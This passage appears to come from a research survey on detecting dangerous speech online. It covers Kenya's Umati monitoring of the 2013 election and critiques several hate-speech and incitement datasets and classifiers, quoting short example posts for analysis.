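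### Why most of the statements came from Facebook

According to iHub, the monitors collected over 7,000 statements in eight months, 90% of them from Facebook and 3% from Twitter. Other accounts give lower totals. Benesch gives 5,683, with more than 83% from Facebook and fewer than 5% from Twitter, and former iHub staff, in iHub's 2018 retrospective, put the total at more than 6,600.

Part of the team's explanation was that Kenyans on Twitter publicly ridiculed people who posted hateful messages, and some of those people retracted their statements or closed their accounts. The team called this "KOT cuffing", after the hashtag for Kenyans on Twitter.

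The design of the platforms probably mattered too. *Countering Online Hate Speech*, a UNESCO study, quotes Umati's final report on how Facebook groups and pages keep a topic going after general interest in it has faded. Facebook users could also post hateful messages in a group while keeping them off their own profiles. On Twitter, all of a person's posts appeared on one timeline, where any follower could object.

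These explanations are plausible, but the percentages do not show that a typical Facebook post was more likely to be hateful than a typical tweet. To compare them, we would need to know how many posts the monitors read on each platform. The monitors also used a special tool to search Facebook statuses. If ridicule made people delete their tweets, some of the missing statements may have been deleted shortly before a monitor looked.

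### Calls for violence before a peaceful election

About one in four of the collected statements, or roughly 1,400 by Benesch's total, called for killing, beating or forcefully evicting people because of their group. The monitors had already selected these statements as hateful, so such calls made up a far smaller but unknown share of everything Kenyans posted. Before the vote, Kagonya Awori, who led the project, wondered whether the writers were "just talking", according to an article archived by News Sniffer.

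Voting and the five days of counting passed calmly. Odinga lost to Uhuru Kenyatta and challenged the result in the Supreme Court, but accepted its ruling. Nothing resembled the aftermath of the 2007 election, though there was still some violence. A separatist group killed at least 13 people on the coast the night before the vote, and Human Rights Watch counted more than 477 deaths in communal violence during 2012 and early 2013. Kaberia (2013), in *Too Little Action on Hate Speech?*, writes that there were no reports of violence known to have started on social media.

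iHub concluded that online hate speech cannot by itself be relied on as a precursor to violence. Sambuli, the research lead at iHub, prefers to treat it as a window on what people already say and believe offline.

The timing of the posts supports this view. iHub found that dangerous speech mostly followed events on the ground, including grenade attacks, a transport strike and a football club's defeat. HumanIPO's *Kenya* (2013) reports that the number of statements doubled between February and March, even excluding the added weekend monitoring. The statements peaked around the vote count and the court case. A measure that rises in response to events gives little early warning of them, although the angry reaction to one event could contribute to the next.

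The calm election is weaker evidence than the timing. Suppose a surge of violent posts raises the chance of mass violence from 10% to 30%. The surge would be a very useful warning, but seven times out of ten no mass violence would follow, so one peaceful election isn't enough to tell it from a worthless warning.

It is also uncertain whether there was a surge at all. *Countering Online Hate Speech* points out that Umati had no baseline, because nobody had collected comparable data in 2007. Accounts of the trend just before the election differ. iHub reported that extremely dangerous statements declined between November and January, while Benesch writes that in January the monitors found inflammatory speech increasing in amount and virulence.

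*Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech* (2013) records that the team's report for March said much of the "violence" had shifted online. iHub likewise suggests that spreading dangerous speech online can count as taking part in violence. Anyone testing whether posts predict violence has to reject this usage, because it makes the posts part of the outcome.

### Did the peace campaigns work?

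Perhaps the posts were a reliable sign of danger and Kenyans acted in time to prevent violence. Musicians, clerics, companies and footballers spent months before the vote appealing for peace, and broadcasters urged viewers to stay calm. Benesch accepts that nobody can accurately measure how much each effort contributed, but considers it "undeniable" that together they played a significant role.

The evidence for particular projects is about people's attitudes. Benesch helped make four episodes of *Vioja Mahakamani*, a popular courtroom comedy, about leaders who stir up hatred. Evaluators from the University of Pennsylvania showed these episodes to one group of Kenyans and unrelated episodes to another. The group that saw the episodes about hatred better understood that leaders often use incitement for their own advantage. Another project, PeaceTXT, sent over 680,000 text messages to more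 than 65,000 subscribers. Of nearly 8,000 who answered a survey, 92% thought the messages had a positive effect, but people who liked the service were probably more likely to answer.

Neither study measured violence, and neither could show what would have happened without the peace campaign. Much else had changed since 2007. The International Criminal Court was prosecuting Kenyatta, his running mate William Ruto and a radio broadcaster over the earlier violence, which probably deterred others. Kenyatta is Kikuyu and Ruto is Kalenjin, so the winning ticket joined leaders from two groups that had fought each other after the previous vote. Odinga took his complaint to court instead of calling for street protests, and police quickly dispersed supporters who tried to protest.

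Some Kenyans thought the calm had a downside. The cartoonist Patrick Gathara described a "peace coma", in which journalists stopped asking hard questions and people suppressed their dissent for fear of starting a war. On this view, the grievances behind the posts remained, and the peaceful election had only postponed the danger.

The campaigns may well have helped, but "undeniable" is too strong. Benesch was involved in several of the projects, and showing their combined effect requires a comparison, just as showing the effect of any one of them would.

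### Or did the posts have too little influence?

The simplest explanation is that the posts reached few people who were likely to act on them. In early 2013 a little over a third of Kenyans were online, and about half of those were on Facebook. They were disproportionately urban, educated and wealthy. Radio stations and newspapers, which had carried inflammatory material in 2007, were careful this time. Kaberia quotes Brice Rambaud, of the media consultancy Internews, as saying that most dangerous speech on social media came from ordinary citizens.

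Benesch reports that 94% of the people who posted hateful or dangerous speech used a name, a figure that includes pseudonyms. iHub found that most were people leaving comments rather than public figures.

Some of the material found an audience, such as a Facebook page called "NOT Another Kikuyu President Please", which Kaberia says drew over 3,000 likes. A post with only ten readers could also matter if they were the members of a gang.

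Umati's records could help to test this explanation. If most of the calls to kill, beat or evict had an N of 1, the monitors judged that the people making them had little influence. iHub's report on the method does not break down these calls by N. The share of extremely dangerous statements can't be used instead, because the table version puts every statement with an M of 3 in that category, whatever its N.

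Limited influence seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap between the posts and the violence, though the campaigns may also have helped. This explanation fits Benesch's framework, in which a violent message is not dangerous speech without a susceptible audience. It would also mean that many statements labelled extremely dangerous were mislabelled. For a statistical forecast, keeping M and N as separate numbers would be better than using the three categories.

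### The attempt to automate Umati

Adding monitors was expensive, since each needed training, a desk and a new computer. In July 2013 the team began a second phase, Umati II, to automate as much of the work as possible. iHub described the phase's progress two years later.

The most advanced part was a program called Trawler, which continually collected posts from Facebook, Twitter and the comment service Disqus. Other software stored the data and tracked the general mood on Twitter.

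A program called Sieve was supposed to reduce this large volume of posts to potentially dangerous statements by searching for patterns of words that might be discriminatory. Sieve was incomplete, and Benesch had warned that searching for words would not be enough.

Tagger was meant to fill in the form, but so far it could only mark Twitter posts as true or false. The program for sorting statements into the three categories was also unfinished, although the rule fits in a small table. The hard part was getting reliable values of M and N.

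iHub hoped to complete the system by the end of 2015. Sambuli later described the collection of hate speech as partly automated, and the team released its code and supported similar projects in Nigeria, Myanmar and South Sudan. Other researchers used the data too. For *Topic Modelling and Event Identification from Twitter Textual Data* (2016), researchers took four sets of tweets from Umati and applied a method that groups words by how often they occur together. This can suggest what people are discussing, but not how dangerous a statement is.

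Automatic monitoring during a crisis remained rare for years. *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021) found no platform that institutions or activists were using to track hate speech automatically in real time, although several existed for analysing posts afterwards.

Benesch recommended using software for "a broad sweep" and people for the finer evaluation, and iHub planned a similar division. The software would collect posts and record details such as the date, the place and the speaker's name. People would still identify the hallmarks and recognise discrimination in posts with no harsh words. They would also make the final classification, because iHub thought only people who lived in a country could properly understand its history and tensions.

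## Datasets collected through threat words and violent events

Searching by hand, as Umati's monitors did, is too slow for most researchers who want to train a classifier. Labelling random posts would waste most of the annotators' time. If one post in 10,000 is dangerous, annotators who read 5,000 random posts will more likely than not find none.

Researchers narrow the pool of posts before anyone labels them. They search for words that are common in threats or for the names of groups that people often attack, or they collect comments on a violent event. This makes labelling affordable, but it also limits the kinds of dangerous speech the dataset can contain.

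### Arabic tweets that threaten "you"

In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) built a dataset of Arabic tweets. They define dangerous language as a statement of intent to physically hurt someone in retribution for something done or not done. Despite the paper's title, this definition describes a threat and mentions neither an audience nor a group.

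The three researchers, all native speakers, began by listing 57 verbs from five varieties of Arabic. Fifty of them, such as "stab" and "slaughter", literally describe physical harm. The other seven are threatening only in certain phrases, such as "I drink your blood".

Searching for the verbs alone would have returned a lot of news and gossip, so the researchers combined each verb with a subject and an object. In Arabic this often produces a single word, such as the one for "I kill you". At first they allowed "I", "we", "he" or "they" as the subject and "you", "him" or "them" as the object. When they searched Twitter for some of these phrases, those with "he" or "they" as the subject were almost never threats. They then kept only phrases in which "I" or "we" harm "you", and dropped milder ones such as "I push you", which left 286 phrases.

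A two-week search for these phrases returned 2.8 million tweets. Two of the researchers labelled a random 1,000 of them as dangerous or safe, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57. They discussed their disagreements, agreed on rules, added about 4,000 more tweets and revised the labels on which they differed. The kappa for all 5,011 tweets was then 0.90.

The second figure mainly measures the disagreement left after the annotators had tried to resolve it, so two people applying the rules separately might not agree as well. They might still do better than 0.57, since the rules settle some common cases, but the paper doesn't report testing this on new tweets.

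The rules involve some guesswork. A threat with a friendly emoji counts as safe, and so does a threat about sport, because fans use "slaughter" and "rape" to describe beating a rival team. A tweet that consists only of "I slaughter you" counts as dangerous, although it could be a joke between friends.

The annotators labelled 1,375 of the 5,011 tweets (27%) dangerous. They judged that the rest were not threats, even though each contained an explicit phrase about hurting "you", which supports Benesch's view that a word list cannot identify dangerous speech. Laughter was one of the clearer signs that a tweet was safe. Some form of "hahaha" appeared in 9.9% of the safe tweets and 1.1% of the dangerous ones.

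### What the search could not find

The more serious problem is the speech that never entered the dataset. These English sentences show roughly what each version of the search would have matched:

| Sentence | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| I will kill you | Yes | Yes |
| They will burn you | Yes | No |
| We will burn them | Yes | No |
| Burn their houses | No | No |
| They are coming to kill us | No | No |

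The final search includes only the first sentence, which is the least like dangerous speech in Benesch's sense. "Burn their houses" urges an audience to attack a third group. "They are coming to kill us" gives the audience a reason to attack first. "We will burn them" invites listeners to join in. The researchers dropped phrases like "We will burn them" along with phrases about what "he" or "they" would do, but their stated reason applies only to the phrases about "he" or "they".

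Most of the collected tweets seem to come from personal exchanges. Of the dangerous tweets, 78% mention another user, and in each of the ten most frequent phrases in the larger collection, a single "I" threatens a single "you". A few tweets address a group. In one, the writer announces that a war is about to begin and tells a crowd of "traitors" that "we will burn you down". Such a tweet could embolden other readers and so be dangerous speech as well as a threat, but the annotators did not label tweets for this.

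Collecting posts by phrase also means that the classifier's recall is measured only on posts containing those phrases. Suppose a platform has 1,000 dangerous posts, and 200 of them contain one of the phrases. A classifier with 60% recall on a test set collected with those phrases would find about 120 of the 200. If it found none of the other 800, its recall on the platform would be 12%, but its measured recall would still be 60%.

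The safe tweets are unusual too, since they are jokes, football boasts and declarations of love that happen to contain a violent phrase. They are useful for training because they are hard to tell from threats. But the training data includes no ordinary tweets about traffic or dinner, so the classifier needs separate testing on random posts.

It is unclear from the paper how rare the phrases are. Alshehri and colleagues also collected 705 million tweets from the timelines of 399,000 users and found the phrases in 107.5 million of them, or 15%. But for the users who had posted the tweets labelled dangerous, they report an average of about four tweets containing the phrases in a timeline of 2,313, or 0.17%. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because people known to have threatened someone are unlikely to use the phrases ninety times less often than everyone else.

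### How well the Arabic classifier did

Before training, the researchers deleted the 286 phrases from the tweets because they had used those phrases to collect the data. "I slaughter you if you do anything" would become "if you do anything". They also removed tweets with fewer than two words left, which reduced the dataset to 4,445 tweets.

This made the task rather artificial. Both safe and dangerous tweets had contained one of the phrases, so its presence alone could not have revealed the label, and a human moderator would see the whole tweet. The score measures how well the surrounding words indicate whether a threat was serious.

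The best classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers can adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. It reached a macro F1 of 59.6%, compared with 37.0% for a program that always answers "safe". The paper elsewhere gives this baseline as 63.97%, which is higher than the classifier's score. That looks like a typing error, because always answering "safe" on the test set's 254 safe and 179 dangerous tweets gives 36.97%.

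The paper also reports an accuracy of 78% for the best classifier, which is inconsistent with its precision and recall of about 60%. On a test set with that mix of tweets, such a classifier could be right at most about 67% of the time. The classifier and the baseline may have been scored on different tweets, in which case the 23-point gap between them is not reliable.

The researchers also added 1,590 offensive tweets from another dataset to the training examples, assuming that dangerous speech is a kind of offensive language. This lowered the macro F1 to 54.1%, so offensive tweets were apparently a poor substitute for threatening ones, even with the threatening phrases removed.

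All these scores date from 2020, and language models have improved a lot since then. A better model would probably separate threats from jokes more accurately, but it would still be learning from a collection that contains almost no incitement.

### Comments on violent events in Bengal

Collecting posts about an event avoids some of these limits, because people can describe it in any words. The Vio-Lens dataset consists of YouTube comments on violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. *BLP-2023 Task 1* (Saha, Junaed and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 27 teams trained classifiers on these comments.

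Annotators sorted 6,046 comments into three classes. The precision and recall here are those of the winning team, DeepBlueAI:

| Class | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violence | 786 | 57% | 85% |
| Passive violence | 2,058 | 86% | 64% |
| Non-violence | 3,202 | 84% | 90% |

In Vio-Lens, direct violence covers killing, rape, vandalism, deportation, and forcing people to give up or change their religion. Saha and colleagues describe it as explicit threats, but the writer of their example, "The shop should be set on fire", doesn't promise to do anything. The Arabic search would have missed that comment, so Vio-Lens comes closer to capturing incitement than the Arabic dataset.

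The passive violence class in Vio-Lens is less useful for finding dangerous speech because it combines justifications of violence with insults and slang. A comment saying that the victims of an attack deserved it may encourage others to condone the attack, but it has the same label as a swear word. The example for this class, a complaint about people who defend the government, contains no violence. Someone training a detector for dangerous speech would need to relabel the comments, whether they used the direct class alone or merged it with the passive one.

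DeepBlueAI won with a macro F1 of 76.04%, a few thousandths of a percentage point ahead of the next team. The organisers' best baseline, a Bangla version of BERT, scored 71.07%, and labelling every comment "non-violence" scored 23.35%. The winner found 171 of the 201 test comments labelled as direct violence, but it also wrongly gave that label to 130 other comments. Its precision would be lower on a live platform, where directly violent comments are rarer.

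All 27 teams got the same 72 comments wrong. One read, in translation, "See you in the field if you say something bad about Qur'an". Annotators labelled it direct violence, presumably because they took meeting in the field to mean a fight. Across all teams, 18% of answers for direct violence comments were "non-violence", so the classifiers often missed the threat altogether instead of mistaking it for abuse.

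### What an event does to the sample

Collecting posts from around the time of violent events is an efficient way to find hostile ones. *Offline events and online hate*, a study of several platforms, found that the daily number of Facebook posts with racial hate speech rose tenfold within days of George Floyd's death in 2020. A month later it was still five times as high as before his death.

Comments on an attack can contain calls for revenge, which may contribute to the next attack. But because they are written afterwards, they are likely to leave out the rumours that circulated in the weeks before. Early warning requires examples of such rumours, including ones from places where no attack followed.

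After a riot, hostile comments may keep naming the same town, politician or temple, and a classifier can learn to treat those names as signs of violence. This raises its test score if comments on that riot are in both the training and test data, but it won't help the classifier with the next riot in another town. A fairer test would use comments on events that were left out of the training data entirely.

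### BASED and its sixteen labels

Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Violence*, tried to separate the kinds of hostility that Vio-Lens merges. Their dataset, BASED, has about 13,000 Bangla comments from social media, many of them about incidents that had provoked communal violence. Annotators first decided whom a comment attacked:

- a religious group
- an ethnic group, such as Rohingya refugees
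- another community, such as speakers of a dialect or people from one district
- a target outside these communities, such as an individual, women, gay people or the state

The annotators then marked one or more of four expressions for each kind of target. Derogation means insults and dehumanization. Antipathy includes hatred and demands for deportation. Prejudication includes stereotypes, false accusations and excuses for mistreatment. Repression means a wish or intention to harm, including calls for others to do harm and prayers for God to do it. Four targets and four expressions make 16 labels, and a comment can have several or none.

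Repression against one of the first three kinds of group is the closest thing in BASED to incitement. In one such comment, the writer asks someone to get a confession from a Rohingya man and then drown him in a river. But repression also includes personal threats and appeals to God, which may affect an audience quite differently. Prejudication includes both ordinary stereotypes and accusations that could frighten people into violence.

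Two annotators labelled each comment, an expert settled their disagreements, and a panel checked the result. The annotation team included members of the targeted communities. Tasnim and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement, so we can't tell how often the annotators disagreed. They also give several figures for the dataset's size. The training, validation and test sets add up to 12,790 comments, but elsewhere they mention 18,740 samples and 20,000 annotated sentences.

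In those three sets, annotators marked 4,619 comments as violent in some way. Only 517 contained repression. Religious groups were the target in 1,221 comments, ethnic groups in 208 and other communities in 62.

The researchers chose comments for BASED partly to represent the different categories. After each batch, they checked which labels were scarce and collected more comments accordingly. The proportions in the dataset therefore depend on what they looked for as well as on what Bangla speakers write, so the data cannot support the researchers' conclusion that religious hostility is particularly common in Bangla text.

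In first attempts without much tuning, a Bangla version of BERT reached a macro F1 of 36.6% on the four targets and 18.5% on all 16 labels. The test set had only 19 examples of attacks on the "other community" group, and the classifier identified none of them correctly, so that label contributed a zero to the average. The scores are weak evidence of whether BASED is a better or worse dataset than Vio-Lens, where the classifiers had three much larger classes to learn.

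The results for repression are more informative than the averages. In the test set, the classifier found 7 of the 36 comments with repression against religious groups, none of the 7 against ethnic groups, and neither of the 2 against other communities. A detector that misses 38 of 45 such comments would be of little use for preventing violence. With so few examples, though, different test comments could have changed the result noticeably.

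### Labelling impact without observing it

Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, label a writer's intent separately from a post's possible impact, which the datasets described so far mix together. Their dataset, I2-HATE, has 3,296 hateful English posts from Twitter (now X). Each post can have one or more of seven intent labels, such as trolling or strategic incitement, and one or more of eight impact labels, such as psychological harm or incitement to violence.

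Singhal and Joshi trained annotators to infer each post's impact from its wording and context. They did not survey readers, study replies or compare the posts with records of attacks. A post that calls a group disease-spreading parasites who should be "eliminated from society" gets three impact labels: dehumanization, incitement to discrimination and incitement to violence. Annotators also considered whether the language resembled the rhetoric of past genocides.

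For single posts there is hardly any alternative to labelling by content, but calling the label "impact" is misleading, because an annotator who marks a post as incitement to violence is reporting that it contains certain language.

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 for a post's impact on society and 0.74 for its writer's intent. Agreement was slightly higher on impact because the instructions list signs to look for under each impact, such as comparisons with vermin. People can agree that a post contains such a comparison without knowing how it affects readers.

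The two sets of labels also overlap by definition. Explicit calls for violence count as a sign of both the "threat and intimidation" intent and the "incitement to violence" impact, which helps explain why 370 of the 445 posts with the first label also have the second. The overlap is therefore not evidence that threats incite violence. A detector of dangerous speech also needs to distinguish frightening a victim from urging on an audience, and the overlapping labels blur that difference.

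The sample is also narrow. The annotators spent two weeks looking for hateful posts that fitted the criteria, so the dataset has no harmless posts to compare them with. The posts are long, with a median of 121 to 142 words depending on the intent. That is too long for a single post from an ordinary X account, so most probably came from paying subscribers.

The paper describes the three annotators as computer science students in one place and as mental health professionals in another. It also says both that they labelled all 3,296 posts and that each labelled "all 2,408 posts". Until Singhal and Joshi explain these contradictions, the kappas should be treated with some caution.

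Classifiers trained on the dataset reached macro F1 scores of up to 90.3% for intent and 82.5% for impact. Four large language models from 2025, given written definitions and at most three examples, did much worse. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 58.2% for impact. The four models tended to give each post too many labels.

Singhal and Joshi take this gap as evidence that their labels capture real subtleties of language. The gap could also exist because the annotators developed conventions during training that aren't in the written definitions. A trained classifier can learn such conventions from examples, whether or not they relate to a post's effects. Stronger language models released since then may do better.

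### Fear without threat words

Some of the speech most likely to make violence seem justified contains no threat. Shankaran and colleagues give the example "Refugees are going to destroy our country again", which neither threatens anyone nor calls for action. The word "again" presupposes that refugees have destroyed the country before.

In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Punyajoy Saha and colleagues searched for words for the target group instead of threat words. They collected messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics between August 2018 and August 2019. They started with a few words for Muslims, used software to suggest words that appeared in similar contexts, and kept the relevant ones. Annotators then read messages containing at least one of these words and decided whether each one was an attempt to instil fear of Muslims.

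The dataset has 4,782 distinct messages, of which 1,142 are labelled as fear speech. One of these claims that several Indian states are about to become Islamic, supports this with invented history, and asks Hindus to share the message to show their unity. Adding near-identical copies brings the totals to 7,845 fear speech posts and 19,107 others. The copies are useful for studying how messages spread, but they give a classifier few new examples to learn from.

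Tools built for hate speech did poorly on these messages. A list of hateful words used in India scored an F1 of 0.53, and an existing hate speech classifier scored 0.49. A commercial program that rates the toxicity of text gave fear speech an average score of 0.48, about the same as WhatsApp messages without fear speech. Hate speech about Muslims from another dataset averaged 0.57.

In 2023, Punyajoy Saha and colleagues published another study using the same definition of fear speech. According to Shankaran and colleagues, the study found that fear speech on social media was widespread and growing, and often reached more people than hate speech. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), which bases its definition on that study, describes fear speech as often sounding reasoned or cautionary. This would help fear speech get past moderators and word filters.

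Searching by target misses messages that only hint at Muslims or say "they" throughout, and a classifier trained on the results may not recognise fear speech about other groups. It also leaves annotators with a harder decision than whether a tweet contains a serious threat. Three people labelled each WhatsApp message after two rounds of training, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.36). Many messages were hundreds of words long, and annotators had to label the whole message as fear speech if any part seemed meant to frighten.

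## Datasets labelled by people who know the targeted communities

Posts found by keyword search still have to be interpreted by someone who knows what they mean. "Aboki" means friend in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) searched for hateful and abusive tweets in Hausa and found mostly neutral ones, because many of their keywords had such double meanings. It is just as easy to mistake a dangerous post for a harmless one. A Kenyan post said that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". An outsider might read this as a comment about crime in a province, but it blames the Luo as a group for something terrible and so hints that they deserve retaliation.

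Outsiders overrate the harm in posts about some groups and underrate it in posts about others, so a simple correction won't remove their mistakes. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) had Americans rate machine-written posts about eight groups, with half the ratings for each post coming from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but less in posts about Asians.

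Two datasets that rely on local knowledge have a label close to dangerous speech. Local fact-checkers both found and labelled the material in XtremeSpeech. For a dataset of anti-Asian tweets, researchers found the tweets and Asian annotators labelled them.

### Fact-checkers as collectors

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes XtremeSpeech, a collection of 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Thirteen fact-checkers from those countries gathered it in 2020 and 2021. They did not work for social media companies, and in their daily work they came across both the people who spread extreme speech and the people it attacks. Some belonged to the attacked groups.

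The labellers worked without a list of keywords. They copied passages from Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp groups and other sources into an online form and labelled each one, and were paid €1.50 a passage. This brought in speech that a search for threats would miss. In one Indian passage, the writer tells a minority that "we are 80%" while they are 18%, and invites them to imagine the result "if we hit back". Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, ran this passage through Perspective, Google's program for rating how toxic a text is, and it scored 0.09 out of 1. A Brazilian fact-checker and LGBTQI+ activist told the researchers that people who post hate in Brazil write that "this is the kind of person who will be looking after our children", but never that such people should die.

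Every passage has one of three labels. Derogatory speech is uncivil about a group or an institution. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm to a vulnerable group.

| Country | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous | Dangerous share | Agreement on "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4,774 | 115 | 220 | 4% | 6% |
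| Germany | 2,643 | 2,340 | 16 | 0.3% | 0% |
| India | 2,225 | 1,422 | 1,361 | 27% | 5% |
| Kenya | 3,389 | 1,024 | 768 | 15% | 57% |
| All | 13,031 | 4,901 | 2,365 | 12% | 19% |

Udupa and colleagues count 828 dangerous passages for Kenya instead of 768, so anyone using the data should check which version they have.

Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the tiny German figure to stricter regulation of speech. They may be right, but the German fact-checkers may also have searched sources with milder speech or set a higher threshold for calling speech dangerous. Because the fact-checkers chose what to collect, the counts can't show which explanation is right or how common dangerous speech is in each country.

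XtremeSpeech contains no neutral passages, because the fact-checkers' time was limited and the team wanted to concentrate on the hard distinctions between kinds of extreme speech. A classifier trained on it would therefore give even a recipe or a football score one of the three labels, so another program would need to screen out ordinary posts first.

### A strict label with a wide idea of harm

The annotation instructions allow the dangerous label only if a passage meets all five of these conditions:

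- the content calls for harm
- the speaker has a high degree of influence over the audience
- the audience has grievances and fears that the speaker can cultivate
- the target group is historically disadvantaged and vulnerable
- the speech has an influential means of spreading

Most of this definition comes from Benesch, who treats only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience as essential. XtremeSpeech uses a stricter definition, under which an anonymous leaflet could not count as dangerous speech. Neither could a rumour that the neighbours are planning an attack, because it contains no call to action.

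The fourth condition has no counterpart in Benesch's definition and is a strange one to apply in Kenya. The Kikuyu are the country's largest ethnic group and were in power when the fact-checkers did their work, but during the violence after the 2007 election they were among those whom other Kenyans called "spots" to remove. Read literally, the condition would exclude that speech from the dangerous class.

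In another respect, XtremeSpeech's dangerous speech label is much looser than Benesch's, because it counts ostracism and deportation as harm, whereas the Dangerous Speech Project counts only direct bodily harm. An influential preacher's call to shun a religious minority could receive the label without making any physical attack more likely. A detector trained on these labels would partly be detecting calls for exclusion.

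The fact-checkers also probably didn't apply all five conditions every time. More than a quarter of the Indian passages are labelled dangerous, and highly influential people are unlikely to have written all of them. The dataset doesn't record who the speakers were, so nobody can check this.

The team repeatedly discussed who counts as a target. The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about the Kikuyu and Kalenjin. One considered them ethnic minorities because other groups united against them, and the other did not, because of their numbers and their hold on power. The team added a new category, "large ethnic groups", and had the affected passages labelled again. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022), a fact-checker in India asked whether communists' frequent online attacks on the right wing in Kerala, where the right wing is a numerical minority, counted as exclusionary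 speech against a minority.

The rules put attacks on politicians in the derogatory class, to protect political debate. A Kenyan fact-checker objected that anything aimed at a politician is also aimed at the politician's followers and ethnic group. The Umati monitor had told Benesch almost exactly the same thing about "I hate Raila". This time the researchers gave way and advised the fact-checkers to label such passages exclusionary and to record the group behind the politician as the target.

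### How much of the disagreement is missing context?

A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled 2,500 passages per country, about half the dataset, to measure agreement. The two agreed on 78% of derogatory passages, 40% of exclusionary ones and 19% of dangerous ones. Kappa for the three labels was 0.23.

The first fact-checker had found the passage in a WhatsApp group or on a page, and could often see who wrote it and how people were responding, but the second saw only the text. At least three of the five conditions (the speaker's influence, the audience's grievances and the means of spreading) depend on such context, so a second fact-checker who followed the instructions strictly could hardly ever choose "dangerous".

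Missing context can't fully explain the low agreement. Whether a passage calls for a group's exclusion is usually clear from the words, yet agreement on the exclusionary label was 13% in Brazil and 12% in Kenya. Kenya's fact-checkers also agreed on 57% of dangerous passages, even though they lacked the same context. However, Kenya's overall kappa was only 0.13, and if one of the two people used the dangerous label often, many of those matches would have happened by chance.

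The XtremeSpeech team did not test whether second annotators would agree more often if they saw the page, the speaker's name and the replies. Suvarna and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a machine-written earlier comment and reply to their posts. With this context, group members and outsiders agreed more on posts about Asian and Black people, but less on posts about the other six groups. Real context might work better, but it would still be rash to assume that the 19% would rise very far.

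Without any context, the fact-checkers agreed fairly well on who a passage attacked, and much more than they did on how dangerous the attack was. Kappa for the target was 0.69 overall and 0.81 in India.

### Models trained in one country and used in another

Maronikolakis and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the three labels. They call their scores F1, but the scores for each class appear to be recall. A baseline that labels every passage derogatory gets 100 for that class in Kenya, but its F1 would be about 79 because about a third of the Kenyan passages have another label.

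A multilingual version of BERT scored 81 for dangerous speech in India, meaning that it found about 81% of the dangerous passages in the development data (the part set aside for comparing models). The paper doesn't report precision, the share of passages labelled dangerous by the classifier that really were dangerous. If the development data had the same mix of labels as the whole Indian set, the classifier misclassified about 160 other passages. Any number of these could have been wrongly labelled dangerous, so its precision could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

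The scores also varied considerably. The same model found 46% of exclusionary passages in the Indian development data and 4% in the Indian test data.

BERT recovered 81% of the Indian dangerous labels, although a second Indian fact-checker had matched only about 5%. It seems unlikely that the program did better through a superior grasp of Indian politics, but it could have scored well partly by detecting passages that mixed languages. In the figures that Udupa and colleagues give for their Perspective test, 71% of the Indian passages that mixed Hindi and English were labelled dangerous, compared with 12% of those in a single language. Perhaps one fact-checker used the dangerous label freely and also collected passages from a source where people mixed languages.

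A shortcut like that would be useless in another country, and the models did perform poorly on countries they weren't trained on. The next table shows the percentage of dangerous passages that the multilingual BERT found in each country, depending on where its training data came from. Germany has too few dangerous passages for a useful test.

| Trained on | Tested in Brazil | Tested in India | Tested in Kenya |
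|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 11 | 81 | 6 |
| Kenya | 10 | 29 | 49 |

Maronikolakis and colleagues conclude that detecting extreme speech takes cultural knowledge that a model can't get from another country's data. That is very plausible, but their experiment varied several other things along with culture. The whole German set had only 16 dangerous passages, too few to train a model to recognise the class in any country. The Brazilian model was trained on data that were 93% derogatory, and it labelled every passage from the other countries derogatory. The languages, platforms and fact-checkers' habits also differed.

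The team tried to remove the language barrier by using only English passages from India and Kenya. A model trained on the Kenyan passages found 75% of the dangerous passages from Kenya but only 19% of those from India, so a shared language was not enough to make the model work in both countries. The reverse test doesn't show whether training carries over from India to Kenya, because the model trained on Indian passages found no dangerous passages from either country. It had very few dangerous examples to learn from. In the Perspective test, only 67 of the Indian passages in English were labelled dangerous.

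Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, collected 9,600 YouTube comments, split equally between India, Kenya and Nigeria, and used one set of guidelines for all three. The labels are about gender rather than violence. Annotators decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. On the second question, a classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.67 when trained on all three countries, but 0.47 when trained on two and tested on the third.

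Lack of data doesn't explain the drop, since models trained on a single country's comments did about as well on that country's comments as models trained on all three countries, despite having fewer examples. The drop was smaller, from 0.83 to 0.75, for the simpler question of whether a comment mentioned gender. These results suggest that a few thousand labelled local posts may be more useful for building a detector of dangerous speech than a larger foreign dataset.

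### From 420,000 tweets to 1,000

*A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech* (Verma, Grover and colleagues, 2024) studies tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic, when attacks on Asian people in the United States rose sharply. It defines violence-provoking speech as speech that explicitly or implicitly promotes violence against members of the targeted community, and takes its framework from the Dangerous Speech Project.

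The researchers first searched for tweets that contained both a term for the pandemic and an anti-Asian slur or similar word. They extended their keyword list with words that appeared in the same tweets or in similar contexts. The search found 418,999 tweets from January 2020 to February 2023. The researchers acknowledge that it missed people who avoid moderation by referring to Asian people only as "they" or "them".

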